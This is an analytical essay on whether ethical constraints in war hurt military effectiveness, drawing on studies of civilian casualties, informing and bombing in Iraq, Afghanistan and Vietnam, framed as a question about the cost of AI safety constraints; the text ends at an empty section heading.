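# Do ethical constraints reduce competitive effectiveness? Evidence from warfare and counterinsurgency, and what it implies for AI safety

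## The question and the terms it needs

An ethical constraint is a rule that forbids some actions even when they look useful for winning. Armies work under many such rules. Soldiers may not, for example, shoot prisoners, poison wells, or bomb a town to frighten its people. Even people who approve of these rules commonly assume that a side that follows them must do worse than a side that doesn't. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on wars, especially wars between states and rebels.

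People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Safety constraints limit what an AI system will do or how developers train and release it. They can reduce performance or require more time or money (the "alignment tax"). If a rival skips them and pulls ahead, the careful developer may have lost the race without making anyone safer. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will select for the AI systems with the fewest ethical constraints.

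### Severity as kindness

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of staff of the Prussian army when it defeated France in 1870–71, made the classic case for removing constraints from war. In 1880 the Institut de Droit International, a society of lawyers, adopted a manual of the laws of land warfare, and the jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli sent him a copy. Moltke replied politely but doubted the manual's premise. "The greatest kindness in war is to bring it to a speedy conclusion," he wrote, in the translation that the Oxford jurist T. E. Holland sent to *The Times*. To that end, he argued, an army should be free to use every method that was not "absolutely objectionable". He rejected the view that weakening the enemy's armed forces was the only lawful aim, and said that an army also had to attack the enemy government's finances, railways, stores and even its prestige.

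Others held the same view. The Lieber Code, which the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War, included the maxim that sharp wars are brief. In a 1902 manual on the usages of war, the German General Staff told its officers that studying military history would guard them against excessive humanitarian notions, and that ruthless severity was very often the only true humanity.

The doctrine joins a causal claim (severity shortens wars) to a moral one (a short, severe war does less harm in total than a long, mild one). The moral claim depends on the causal one, which Moltke's own war supports rather poorly. The Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan in September 1870, and Moltke considered the campaign settled. But a new government in Paris fought on for months. French irregulars ambushed Prussian troops, the Prussians burned villages in reprisal, and the fighting grew more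 savage. Moltke blamed the French government for prolonging the war. He may have been right, but an army can control only the violence it inflicts, not how long the enemy will endure it.

Japan's surrender in August 1945 is a better example for the doctrine, since it came within days of the two atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week as the bombings, and historians still disagree about how much each event contributed to the surrender.

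Moltke and the General Staff both accepted that war needed some rules. The 1902 manual ruled out poison, assassination and the killing of helpless prisoners, and gave armies' own advantage as one reason they had come to accept such limits. Bluntschli told Moltke that he too believed in waging war energetically, but he objected that treating everything as permitted adds suffering "without necessity, and without utility". So the two men disagreed largely about which harsh measures are useful, and neither had the data to settle it. Governments have continued to act as if the answer were obvious. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes mass violence, the systematic and intentional targeting of non-combatants by a government, as still one of the most common state responses to an insurgency.

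### The subset argument

There is a simple piece of mathematics behind the intuition that constraints must cost something. Let S be the set of all actions open to a side, let S′ be the smaller set that its rules allow, and let u(a) be the payoff from action a. Then

max u(a) over S′ ≤ max u(a) over S.

The inequality holds because the best action in S′ is also in S, so a side that may choose from all of S can always do at least as well. The gap between the two maxima is the loss in effectiveness caused by the constraint. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if the best action in S is also in S′. The inequality does not determine how large the loss is.

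The argument also rests on three assumptions: that the actor judges payoffs correctly, that other people's behaviour does not depend on which options the actor keeps, and that the payoff measured is the one that decides the contest. An invented example shows what happens when each assumption fails. An army fighting rebels in one district can either arrest suspects whom villagers point out or shell the villages from which the rebels fire. Arrests give it a 50% chance of holding the district in the long run, and shelling gives it 60%. A rule against shelling then lowers the army's chance by ten percentage points, as the argument predicts.

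Suppose the commander believes that shelling offers 60% when it really offers 40%. He shells if he is free to and gets 40%, whereas under the rule he makes arrests and gets 50%. The rule can help even if he isn't biased towards shelling. Suppose shelling is the better choice (60% against 50%) in a fraction p of cases and the worse choice (40% against 50%) in the rest, and the commander judges any given case correctly with probability q. Compared with never shelling, he gains ten points in a share pq of cases, where he is right to shell, and loses ten points in a share (1 − p)(1 − q), where he shells by mistake. The rule raises his average result when the second share is larger, which simplifies to p + q < 1. If shelling is the better choice one time in five, he has to be right more than four times in five for the freedom to shell to improve his average result. When p + q < 1, a commander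 who knew his own error rate would hold his fire without any rule, so the rule is useful to a commander who trusts his judgement too much.

Commanders often misjudge bombardment by failing to count the anger it causes. *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence* (Kalyvas 2012) quotes a Chechen fighter speaking after a Russian atrocity: "I hadn't wanted to fight, they made me!" The payoff from shelling includes the recruits it creates for the enemy, so counting them correctly is consistent with the argument's assumptions.

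The result can change when people react to the mere fact that the army *could* shell. Villagers may avoid talking to soldiers for fear of bringing artillery fire on their own street, and some may join the rebels early for protection. Suppose that arrests offer only 35% and shelling 45% as long as shelling remains possible, but arrests offer 50% under a rule against shelling that the villagers know about and believe. The free army then gets 45% at best and the bound army gets 50%, even though the commander has estimated every number correctly. The subset argument doesn't apply here because it compares two sets of actions on one payoff function, and in this case each set has its own. The gain depends on commitment, which means giving up an option in a way that others can see and rely on, so a secret rule would not produce it.

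A rule can also reduce an army's effectiveness more when the enemy knows about it. Rebels who learn that the army will not shell villages may move their guns into them. If that cuts the value of arrests to 40%, while an army allowed to shell would still have had 60%, the rule reduces effectiveness by twenty points instead of ten.

The remaining assumption concerns what the actor is trying to maximise. Suppose headquarters grades the commander on rebels killed, and that shelling kills twelve a month while arrests remove four. The rule lowers his total by eight a month, and the subset argument is right that he does worse by that measure. But if shelling also lowers the chance of holding the district, it is the wrong measure. General Stanley McChrystal made this point in a directive to his troops when he took command in Afghanistan in 2009. "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed,"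 he wrote. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reproduces part of the directive.

### Insurgency and the two kinds of violence

The rebels in the example are insurgents, members of an armed group that is much weaker than the state it fights and survives by living among the population. Counterinsurgency is the state's effort to defeat such a group. These wars are usually asymmetric conflicts, in which one side is militarily much stronger than the other. Many are also civil wars, which Kalyvas defines as armed combat inside a recognised state between parties who were subject to a common authority when the fighting began.

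Restraint, which here means using less force against civilians or prisoners than one could, is more likely to bring military benefits in counterinsurgency than in ordinary interstate war. An army fighting insurgents needs civilians to tell it who the insurgents are and where they have put the bombs. Felter and Shapiro discuss a contrasting case from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. Soldiers clearing a French town had to decide whether to shout a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar that might hold Germans or a French family. A warning would have put the soldiers in greater danger. Killing the family would have been a tragedy, but in Felter and Shapiro's judgement it would have had little military consequence, because dead civilians do not stop an army from massing firepower and seizing ground. A finding that restraint helped an army in Afghanistan is therefore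 weak evidence that it would have helped one at Verdun.

Violence against civilians in these wars can be selective or indiscriminate. Selective violence targets individuals for what they are believed to have done, such as informing, while indiscriminate violence targets people for where they live or what group they belong to. Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004) that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive under quite common conditions. A side that judged payoffs correctly would not keep choosing a method that hurts it, so the frequency of indiscriminate violence suggests either that it works better than Kalyvas thinks or that one of the assumptions above regularly fails. Kalyvas considers four explanations: truncated data, ignorance, institutional constraints, and the greater resources selective violence requires. He puts the most weight on the last, since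 selective violence requires knowing who did what, while shelling a village requires knowing only where it is.

If armies use indiscriminate violence because they lack information, their violence should be less discriminate where they know less. Schutte (2017), in *Geographic Determinants of Indiscriminate Violence in Civil Wars*, tested this on individual events from eleven insurgencies and found that distance from an actor's centres of power largely explained the occurrence of indiscriminate violence. Schutte proposes that an armed force far from its bases can no longer tell the enemy's collaborators from bystanders. This explains why armies use such violence, but it doesn't show whether it works for them.

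### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of the law of armed conflict provide most of the protection civilians have during attacks. Both appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. One of them, distinction, requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack and prohibits acts whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

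Proportionality covers civilians whom an attack harms but does not target. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 sets out steps for applying both rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it.

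Proportionality weighs incidental harm against military advantage, so a more valuable target can justify more harm, which limits how much advantage the rule can make an army give up. The ban on attacking civilians applies however large the expected advantage. Article 51 also covers the rebels who move their guns into the villages. It forbids using civilians as shields, but adds that one side's violation does not release the other from its own obligations, even if meeting them puts that side at a military disadvantage.

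Legal and political science categories of violence only partly overlap. In the Protocol, an "indiscriminate attack" is one that is not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A massacre of all the men in a village is indiscriminate violence in Kalyvas's sense, but in law it is a direct attack on civilians. Selective violence can be just as illegal, since a death squad that correctly identifies and kills an informer has still killed a civilian. A study that finds selective violence effective therefore does not show that lawful violence is effective.

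By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as customary law, which applies to internal as well as international conflicts, according to the ICRC's casebook, so they bind counterinsurgents even outside the treaty. Commanders also issue rules of engagement, orders on when and how soldiers may use force, which can be stricter than the law. The rules in Afghanistan in 2009 were stricter because senior officers had concluded that standards suitable for interstate war did not protect civilians enough for the war they were trying to win.

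### Three measures of effectiveness

"Effective" can mean reducing attacks next month, controlling territory, or winning the war. Monthly attacks are the easiest to study because armies log them by date and place. Much of the quantitative evidence that Felter and Shapiro cite consists of counts of attacks and of tips from civilians in the weeks after soldiers harmed someone. But a quiet month may mean that the insurgents are beaten, that they have moved elsewhere, or that they control the area so completely that they have nobody left to attack.

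Control of territory is closer to what the two sides are fighting over, though an army can gain it by sending in large numbers of troops and lose it when they leave. Winning the war ultimately matters most, and success on the other measures does not guarantee it. By September 1870 Prussia had done very well on the battlefield but still had months of war ahead. It still won, so if its reprisals strengthened French resistance, they prolonged the war and led to more Prussian deaths without changing the result.

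Armies choose when to be harsh, and this creates selection effects, which are misleading comparisons that arise because a policy is chosen in cases that already differed. Brutality will look like a cause of defeat if governments turn to it mainly when they are losing, even if it helps a little, and like a cause of victory if they use it mainly against weak opponents. The best remedy is a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. Researchers can sometimes find one for shells landing on villages, but nobody has found one for entire wars, where good evidence would be most useful.

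### Zero, bearable and decisive costs

A constraint can hinder an army without making it lose the war. Some constraints hinder it practically not at all. Article 57 requires an attacker choosing between several targets to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least, but only when the targets offer a similar military advantage, so the attacker loses little more than the time spent comparing them. Other constraints make the war longer or lead to more of the army's soldiers dying, but the same side still wins.

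A decisive cost is a loss of strength large enough, or compounding fast enough, to change who wins. Whether a loss is decisive depends on the opponent as much as on the constraint. Suppose the stronger side always wins, and one side's ethical rules reduce its strength by a tenth. If that side starts at 100, it drops to 90, which is enough to beat a rival at 70 but not one at 95. When the loss compounds, strength lost in one round also reduces what the side can build for the next, so a loss that is bearable at first may become decisive.

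## Civilian casualties, information and recruitment in Iraq and Afghanistan

When soldiers kill civilians, the survivors may stop giving them information about the rebels, and some may take up arms. Either response would give an army a selfish reason for restraint. Researchers have looked for both in Iraq and Afghanistan by comparing the military's attack logs with records of civilian deaths. The evidence that civilians withheld information comes mainly from Iraq, and the evidence that they took up arms comes mainly from Afghanistan. Most of the measured effects are small.

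### The information model

Soldiers may not recognise rebels who live among civilians, but neighbours usually do, because they see them bury bombs, store weapons or prepare ambushes. If a neighbour tells the army, it can raid the house or clear the road before the attack. Rebel attacks should therefore increase if people report less after soldiers kill civilians, and fall if people report more after rebels kill civilians.

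Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) argue in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* that information matters this much only if some civilians know what the rebels are doing and the army is strong and mobile enough to act on what it learns. They argue that Iraq met both conditions. At a 2006 council meeting in the town of Tal Afar, a Shia sheikh told his Sunni colleagues that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground" and that some of those present knew who they were.

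Their model has three players: the rebels, the government and the community. The community leans towards the rebels by an amount n, which only the community knows. The government chooses a level of services, g, and how hard to fight the rebels. At the same time the rebels choose a level of violence, v, which also makes life worse for civilians. The community moves last and decides whether to inform. In the simplest version it informs when

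v + g > n,

that is, when the rebels' violence and the government's services together outweigh its leaning towards the rebels. If n is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lowest value n₁ and a highest value n₂, the probability that the community informs is

(v + g − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁).

In the model, rebels limit their violence because more of it makes civilians more likely to inform on them. Its main prediction is that rebels have to reduce violence further when the government improves services. Berman and colleagues tested this on $2.9 billion of small American reconstruction projects in Iraq, most of which local commanders chose. Across districts, total reconstruction spending was associated with more violence. But they found that spending on the small projects reduced attacks, particularly when the projects were very small and from 2007 on, when the United States sent extra troops.

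Government forces can also harm civilians, and *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) describes the model as including this harm. If h stands for it, the community informs when v + g − h > n. Suppose n is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, v and g are both 3, and h is 0. The community then has a 60% chance of informing. If soldiers start shooting carelessly and h rises to 1, the chance falls to 50%, and the rebels can raise their violence, v, from 3 to 4 before the chance returns to 60%.

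The same reasoning applies to the rebels. Victor Corpus, a communist guerrilla in the Philippines who later became a general in the army he had fought, said that guerrillas kept strict discipline because a hostile population would get them "ambushed left and right".

### Telling revenge from silence

Civilian deaths may also help the rebels recruit. A man whose brother dies at a checkpoint may join them to avenge him. Commentators on Afghanistan often expect this among Pashtuns, the ethnic group of most Taliban members, because the Pashtun social code puts a high value on personal revenge.

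Withheld tips and rebel recruitment both predict more attacks after soldiers kill civilians, so counting attacks alone can't distinguish them. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) separates them by timing. A withheld tip matters within days, because the army misses a bomb or weapons cache it would otherwise have found. A recruit takes longer to matter because the rebels must first absorb him into a unit. The paper also considers whether rebels use the deaths as propaganda to recruit people who live far away, and whether the operation that killed the civilians also left the rebels less able to attack for a while.

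| Mechanism | What changes after soldiers kill civilians | Expected effect on rebel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Civilians share less with the army | A rise within about two weeks that soon fades |
| Revenge | Relatives and neighbours join the rebels | A rise lasting months, in the same district |
| Propaganda | Angry people elsewhere join too | A rise lasting months, in other districts as well |
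| Capacity | The rebels lose leaders or weapons in the same operation | A fall within about two weeks that soon fades |

Which mechanism matters more should depend on the rebels' main problem. In a city full of soldiers, a single tip can quickly lead to a raid, so the main problem is exposure. In thinly garrisoned countryside, the army can do less with a tip, and the main problem may be finding enough fighters. Condra and colleagues therefore expected information to matter more in Iraq and recruitment more in Afghanistan.

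### Attacks and tips in Iraq

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro followed Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They used military logs of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces, and data on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. They studied civilians killed in fighting between the Coalition and the insurgents, not victims of sectarian murder.

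Their causal argument relies on the role of chance in civilian deaths. Whether a stray round kills anyone depends partly on who happens to be standing near a window. The number of attacks in a district in one week strongly predicted the number in the next (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians the Coalition killed in one week barely predicted the number it killed in the next (0.04). Chance is not the only factor, since some units are more aggressive than others and some districts more dangerous. So they grouped district-weeks with similar levels and trends of attacks over the preceding weeks, and tested whether more attacks followed when the Coalition had killed more civilians.

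Each civilian death that the Coalition caused predicted about 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two people and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so such an incident would predict roughly 0.9 extra attacks that week. Felter and Shapiro put the total at about two extra attacks over two weeks. Districts averaged about six attacks a week over the whole period, so an increase of 0.9 is noticeable but not dramatic. The effect disappeared after two to five weeks.

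Fewer attacks followed when insurgents killed civilians, but this result is weaker, and in the matched comparison it is too small to distinguish from zero. The article states that a typical insurgent-caused incident led to 3.6 fewer attacks in a mid-sized mixed district, but calculating the effect from its own estimate gives about 0.4.

Some details fit the information mechanism well. The effects came from the more urban districts, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and insurgents find it harder to identify an informer. After Coalition killings, gun attacks and roadside bombs increased while rocket and mortar fire decreased. Insurgents can fire a rocket from far away with little risk that a neighbour will expose them, so they should rely on rockets less when people stop informing. Simple anger does not explain this shift. Condra and Shapiro also doubt that popular demands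 for revenge produced the extra attacks, because that would mean insurgents had previously been attacking less than they could. Revenge may still be part of why civilians stay silent, because withholding information is an easy and safe way to punish the army.

Condra and Shapiro had no data on the tips themselves, which were secret. Shaver and Shapiro later obtained declassified briefings and read weekly tip counts from the graphs, which covered 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. Iraqis sent the tips through a national hotline, local phone lines, e-mail and personal contacts. According to one internal document, three out of four calls to the tip lines were harassment or death threats, but the graphs showed only tips that the operators had judged useful.

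Each civilian death the Coalition caused predicted about 0.8 fewer tips in the province the following week, and each death insurgents caused predicted about 0.5 more. For the median Coalition incident, the loss was about 1.6 tips, or about 7% of the 24 useful tips the median province received each week. The estimates changed little when Shaver and Shapiro removed any one province or controlled for earlier trends in fighting and informing.

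A single tip could be very valuable. Shaver and Shapiro (2017), *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, gives examples of tips about targets ranging from two roadside bombs near Kirkuk to a bomb factory with canisters of chlorine and barrels of nitric acid. Tips also helped American forces find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. But the data do not show whether the tips people withheld after a killing were this valuable or trivial.

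### A slower reaction in Afghanistan

For Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues used records from a cell that the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force there, had set up to track civilian casualties. The records for January 2009 to March 2010 list 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents caused more than 86% of these casualties. The researchers divided the data into two-week periods and again matched districts with similar recent violence, this time also matching on ethnic make-up and season.

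The researchers found no reliable short-run effect. Attacks rose slowly after ISAF harmed civilians, and the effect peaked 14 weeks after the incident. The rise occurred almost entirely in Pashtun areas, and harm to civilians in neighbouring districts had no clear effect. This is what we would expect if victims' relatives and neighbours were joining the insurgency, and it is poor evidence for the common belief that news of a distant air strike brings the Taliban recruits. However, the researchers did not observe recruitment directly; they inferred it from when and where the attacks occurred.

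The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. For an average district of 83,000 people, the paper's abstract and results report one extra attack in the six weeks after a typical incident, which killed or wounded two civilians. The introduction reports six extra attacks. The regressions are also less clear than the matched comparison. They show a lasting rise in roadside bombs, about one more in the two months after an incident with ten casualties, but no lasting rise in total attacks. Condra and colleagues prefer the bomb figures because insurgents start nearly all bomb attacks, whereas either side can start a gunfight. That is reasonable, but it makes the regression result depend on which attacks one counts.

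Felter and Shapiro report that ISAF's own analysts reached a similar conclusion in April 2010, when they found that attacks on ISAF increased for 14 weeks after it killed civilians.

When Condra and colleagues applied the same two-week method to Iraq, they found no lasting rise in attacks. If anything, attacks fell, although the districts they compared had not been very similar beforehand. This difference between crowded, heavily garrisoned Iraq and rural Afghanistan fits what they expected, but two countries are too few to show whether it came from troop numbers, cities, Pashtun custom or something else.

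### Who gets the blame

Civilians do not always react to the same harm in the same way. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed people in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. Asking villagers directly whether they support the Taliban is dangerous and unlikely to get honest answers, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers ask some respondents what they think of a policy, and ask others the same question after telling them that the Taliban or ISAF supports the policy. If people like the policy less when told that ISAF backs it, the difference measures their dislike of ISAF, without anyone having to state an opinion about either side.

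People whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but people whom the Taliban had harmed did not support ISAF more. Lyall and colleagues attribute this to group loyalty, with people excusing fighters from their own group but blaming outsiders for the same act. However, the experiment randomised the endorsements but not the harm. ISAF may have done more of its shooting in villages that already favoured the Taliban, and people who disliked ISAF may have been more willing to report that it had harmed them.

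The risks of responding were also unequal, as Shaver and Shapiro point out. An Iraqi who was angry with the Coalition could punish it by doing nothing, which was what most people did anyway. Punishing the insurgents meant phoning in a tip, and insurgents who found the call on someone's phone at a checkpoint would almost certainly torture and kill the caller. Even if civilians hated both sides equally, the Coalition would lose more tips from its own killings than it gained from the insurgents' killings. The data point this way (0.8 fewer tips after Coalition killings, against 0.5 more after insurgent killings), but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

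In Afghanistan the imbalance looks larger. In the matched comparison, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians, and ISAF's analysts found that attacks on ISAF rose somewhat. So a foreign army that harmed civilians could expect more attacks, while the Taliban, who caused most of the civilian casualties, seem to have suffered little as a result in the short run. A constrained army cannot count on its enemy's cruelty to win people over. But it has more to gain from restraint than its enemy does, at least where people see it as the outsider.

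The Taliban's leaders apparently thought civilian deaths did their movement some harm. Condra and Shapiro note that in their 2009 rule book, the leaders told fighters to take "the utmost steps" to avoid killing civilians in suicide attacks.

### Payments and aid after harm

American commanders in Iraq could give condolence payments to the families of civilians killed by their forces. In *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), Daniel Silverman found that insurgent violence was lower where the Americans had paid. Commanders decided whom to pay, though, so the comparison is open to selection effects. They may have paid more readily where they already had good relations with local leaders.

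Aid does not always increase support for the government. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, ran a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar, offering some job training, some cash and some both. This was ordinary aid, not compensation for harm. Training alone barely changed whom they supported. Cash alone briefly increased support for the government, but support for the Taliban then grew. Only the combination produced a gain in support for the government that lasted months.

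If compensation does reduce later attacks, it weakens one military argument for restraint, because an army could shoot freely and compensate victims afterwards. That policy would be worse for civilians than restraint. Compensation may also work less well once people expect it, and payments from an army that keeps killing people might seem insulting.

### Small effects and doubtful comparisons

On these estimates, the Coalition in Iraq would have gained few extra tips in the short run by killing no civilians. In the tip data, it killed an average of 1.7 civilians per province per week. At 0.8 tips lost per death, killing none would have brought in about 1.3 more tips per province per week, compared with an average of 212. The median was 24, and a few provinces received far more.

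A similar calculation is possible for Afghanistan. ISAF caused at most 14% of the 4,077 civilian casualties, or about 570. At two casualties per incident, that is around 285 incidents. If each led to one extra attack, the extra attacks would equal about 1% of the 24,937 combat incidents in the data. If the effect continued at the same rate for six months, they would equal about 5%.

These sums may understate the total effect. The studies measure changes after particular deaths and control for each place's longer-term level of violence or informing. If a town stopped trusting the army in 2004 and never resumed, comparing one week in 2007 with the next would not reveal that loss. The studies also cover armies that were already trying to spare civilians, in Afghanistan under tighter rules from July 2009, so they give little idea of what would have happened if those armies had killed ten times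 as many people. The reaction might have been ten times as strong, or fear might have kept people quiet and obedient.

The deaths also may not have been a matter of luck. An army that expects attacks may raid more houses and kill more civilians before attacks that would have happened anyway. Condra and Shapiro found no sign of this in most of their tests, but one gave what they call "some reason for concern" about the Coalition figures. The concern shrank when they dropped 693 unusual district-weeks. The difference in size between their two main estimates is more worrying. Their regression gives 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death, about a sixtieth of the matched estimate. Both estimates are positive, so the direction is fairly secure, but the figure of "two extra attacks" depends on the matching.

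The comparison also measures the benefit of fewer civilian deaths but not any military disadvantage of the rules that prevent them. The studies estimate what happens when similar fighting kills more or fewer civilians. A rule that limits shelling or air strikes saves civilians by changing how the army fights, and it may let some insurgents escape. A commander could therefore accept all the estimates above and still conclude that a particular rule was too strict.

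### From attacks to outcomes

Condra and Shapiro studied only short-term changes in attacks. An operation that provokes attacks for a few weeks could still help end an insurgency, for instance by pushing its leaders towards a settlement.

Anbar, a mostly Sunni province in western Iraq, is the most promising case for a link between information and outcomes. Berman and colleagues describe residents who had long known who the insurgents were but lacked the will or the means to resist them. In 2006 local leaders began sharing what they knew with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose briefly that summer, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. Some analysts think that residents turned against the insurgency because foreign militants had killed too many of them, which would mean that the insurgents lost the province through brutality. Others think that the local militias who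 made up most of the insurgency simply changed sides. In that case the Coalition gained fighters as well as informers, and anger over civilian deaths may have played little part.

The Taliban caused most of the civilian casualties recorded in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, yet they took Kabul in August 2021. ISAF's efforts to spare civilians may have reduced attacks on its soldiers, but they did not produce a government that could survive without foreign troops. The defeat does not show that a harsher campaign would have done better, because nobody knows how many more Afghans it would have driven to the Taliban.

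## Whether bombardment deters rebels: Vietnam and Chechnya compared

Armies have fought other insurgencies with far less restraint than in Iraq and Afghanistan. The United States routinely bombarded villages in South Vietnam in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Russia did so in Chechnya after 1999. In both wars, some villages came under fire for reasons that had little to do with the villages, so researchers could compare them with similar villages that were not hit. They found that bombing strengthened the insurgents in Vietnam, but that rebel attacks fell after shelling in Chechnya.

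### Threats that villagers can escape

Bombardment deters if people stop helping rebels because they fear being bombed for it. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, expected reprisals in Vietnam to "set a higher price for the future upon all adventures of guerrilla warfare". *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reproduces an American leaflet that threatened villagers who helped the Viet Cong, South Vietnam's communist insurgents. Under a picture of a flattened village, it read, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this".

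A threat deters people only if they can escape it by behaving differently, and a villager often can't escape a bomb that way, as Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas point out in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). Suppose the army hunts rebels one by one, so that a young man has a 1% chance of dying this year if he stays at home and a 10% chance if he joins them. If the army shells his whole village instead, he may face a 5% risk either way, and joining is no more dangerous than staying. If the rebels have tunnels and lookouts, his risk might be 3% with them and 5% at home, so the shelling gives him a reason to join.

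Kocher and colleagues accept that a whole village might still escape bombardment by getting rid of its rebels, but only where villagers can act together against armed men or persuade them to fight differently. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, gives examples of villagers doing so. In Vietnam and wartime France, some petitioned rebels to stop fighting near them. In Algeria whole villages went over to the government, and in Guatemala and Kenya villagers formed militias to keep the rebels out. Lyall argues that shelling can turn villagers against the rebels by showing that the rebels cannot protect them and that their presence endangers everyone. Very heavy shelling can also empty the countryside that feeds the rebels, a different mechanism from deterrence.

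For the threat to work, the army must also shell villages that help the rebels more often than it shells villages that don't. Otherwise, villagers gain nothing by expelling the rebels.

### A rounding rule in Vietnam

American forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. Comparing bombed places with unbombed ones would be misleading, because planners targeted places where the Viet Cong were already strong. According to Kocher and colleagues, hamlets fully under insurgent control in 1969 were bombed about ten times as often as hamlets fully under government control.

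Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using a quirk in how the Americans graded hamlets, the clusters of houses that made up a village. American advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer grouped most of the answers into nineteen topics. For each topic, it used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the hamlet belonged to each of five classes, from A (very secure, 5 points) to E (very insecure, 1 point). It then averaged the points, weighting them by the probabilities, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

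Suppose that on one topic a hamlet has a 60% chance of being an A, a 29% chance of being a B and an 11% chance of being a C. Its score is

0.60 × 5 + 0.29 × 4 + 0.11 × 3 = 4.49,

which rounds to 4, a B. If one percentage point moves from B to A, the score becomes 4.50 and rounds to 5, an A.

The program then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4 but two 5s made a 5. A tiny difference on one topic could therefore change the whole hamlet's grade. Military planners saw only this overall grade, which was one factor they considered when allocating air strikes in advance.

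The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from the surviving answers and from documents describing the formula. They then compared hamlets just below a cut-off with hamlets just above it. Which side a hamlet fell on was close to chance. Advisers in the field could not have deliberately moved a hamlet across a cut-off, because the probabilities in the formula were classified and the calculation needed a mainframe. The probabilities were also fairly arbitrary. Some came from a survey of officers, whose answers varied so much that the designers threw out the extremes and averaged the rest.

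Hamlets just above and just below a cut-off looked alike before the computer graded them. In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the cut-offs than for those just above. The average share was 28%. In a 1969 trial in which planners did not receive the computer's grades, the grades made no difference to later bombing. The grades also had no immediate effect on where ground troops operated, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of bombardment.

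More bombing helped the Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin estimate that moving from no strikes to the average level (strikes in about a quarter of months) made an active guerrilla squad in the village 27 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 38%. It made an active Viet Cong political branch, which recruited people and extorted money from them, 25 points more likely. The chance of a Viet Cong attack on local security forces, officials or civilians in a given month rose by 9 points, compared with an average of 16%. Bombing also weakened the government's hold. Systematic tax collection became 25 points less likely, compared with an average of 70%, and fewer people took part in non-communist civic organisations.

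The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so more squads meant more fighters, not fighters moving in from elsewhere. Nearby villages did not become safer either. Dell and Querubin suspect that grievances mattered more than poverty, because the measurable economic damage was weaker and came later than the loss of security.

The headline figures, however, are extrapolations. Falling below a cut-off raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the difference between no bombing and the average. The same estimates imply that hamlets just below the cut-off were only four or five percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad than those just above it. Getting from there to 27 points requires assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing.

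The results also apply only to strikes based on fairly weak intelligence, in places where the government still had some hold. About four-fifths of the observations lay near the two highest cut-offs, between A and B and between B and C, and the advisers did not collect answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled. Planners with good intelligence about a headquarters or weapons store would have bombed it whatever the hamlet's grade, so the results don't show that bombing a known Viet Cong base was useless.

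The American threat was real. A hamlet just above the highest cut-off had about a 5% chance of a strike in a given month, compared with nearly 75% for one just below the lowest. A hamlet that got rid of its insurgents could therefore expect much less bombing. But villagers may not have known this, because leaflets could drift for many kilometres and the warnings were so frequent and general that people could not easily tell whether their own village was on a target list. Even villagers who understood the threat still had to evict armed men to avoid it.

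### An earlier study of the same bombing

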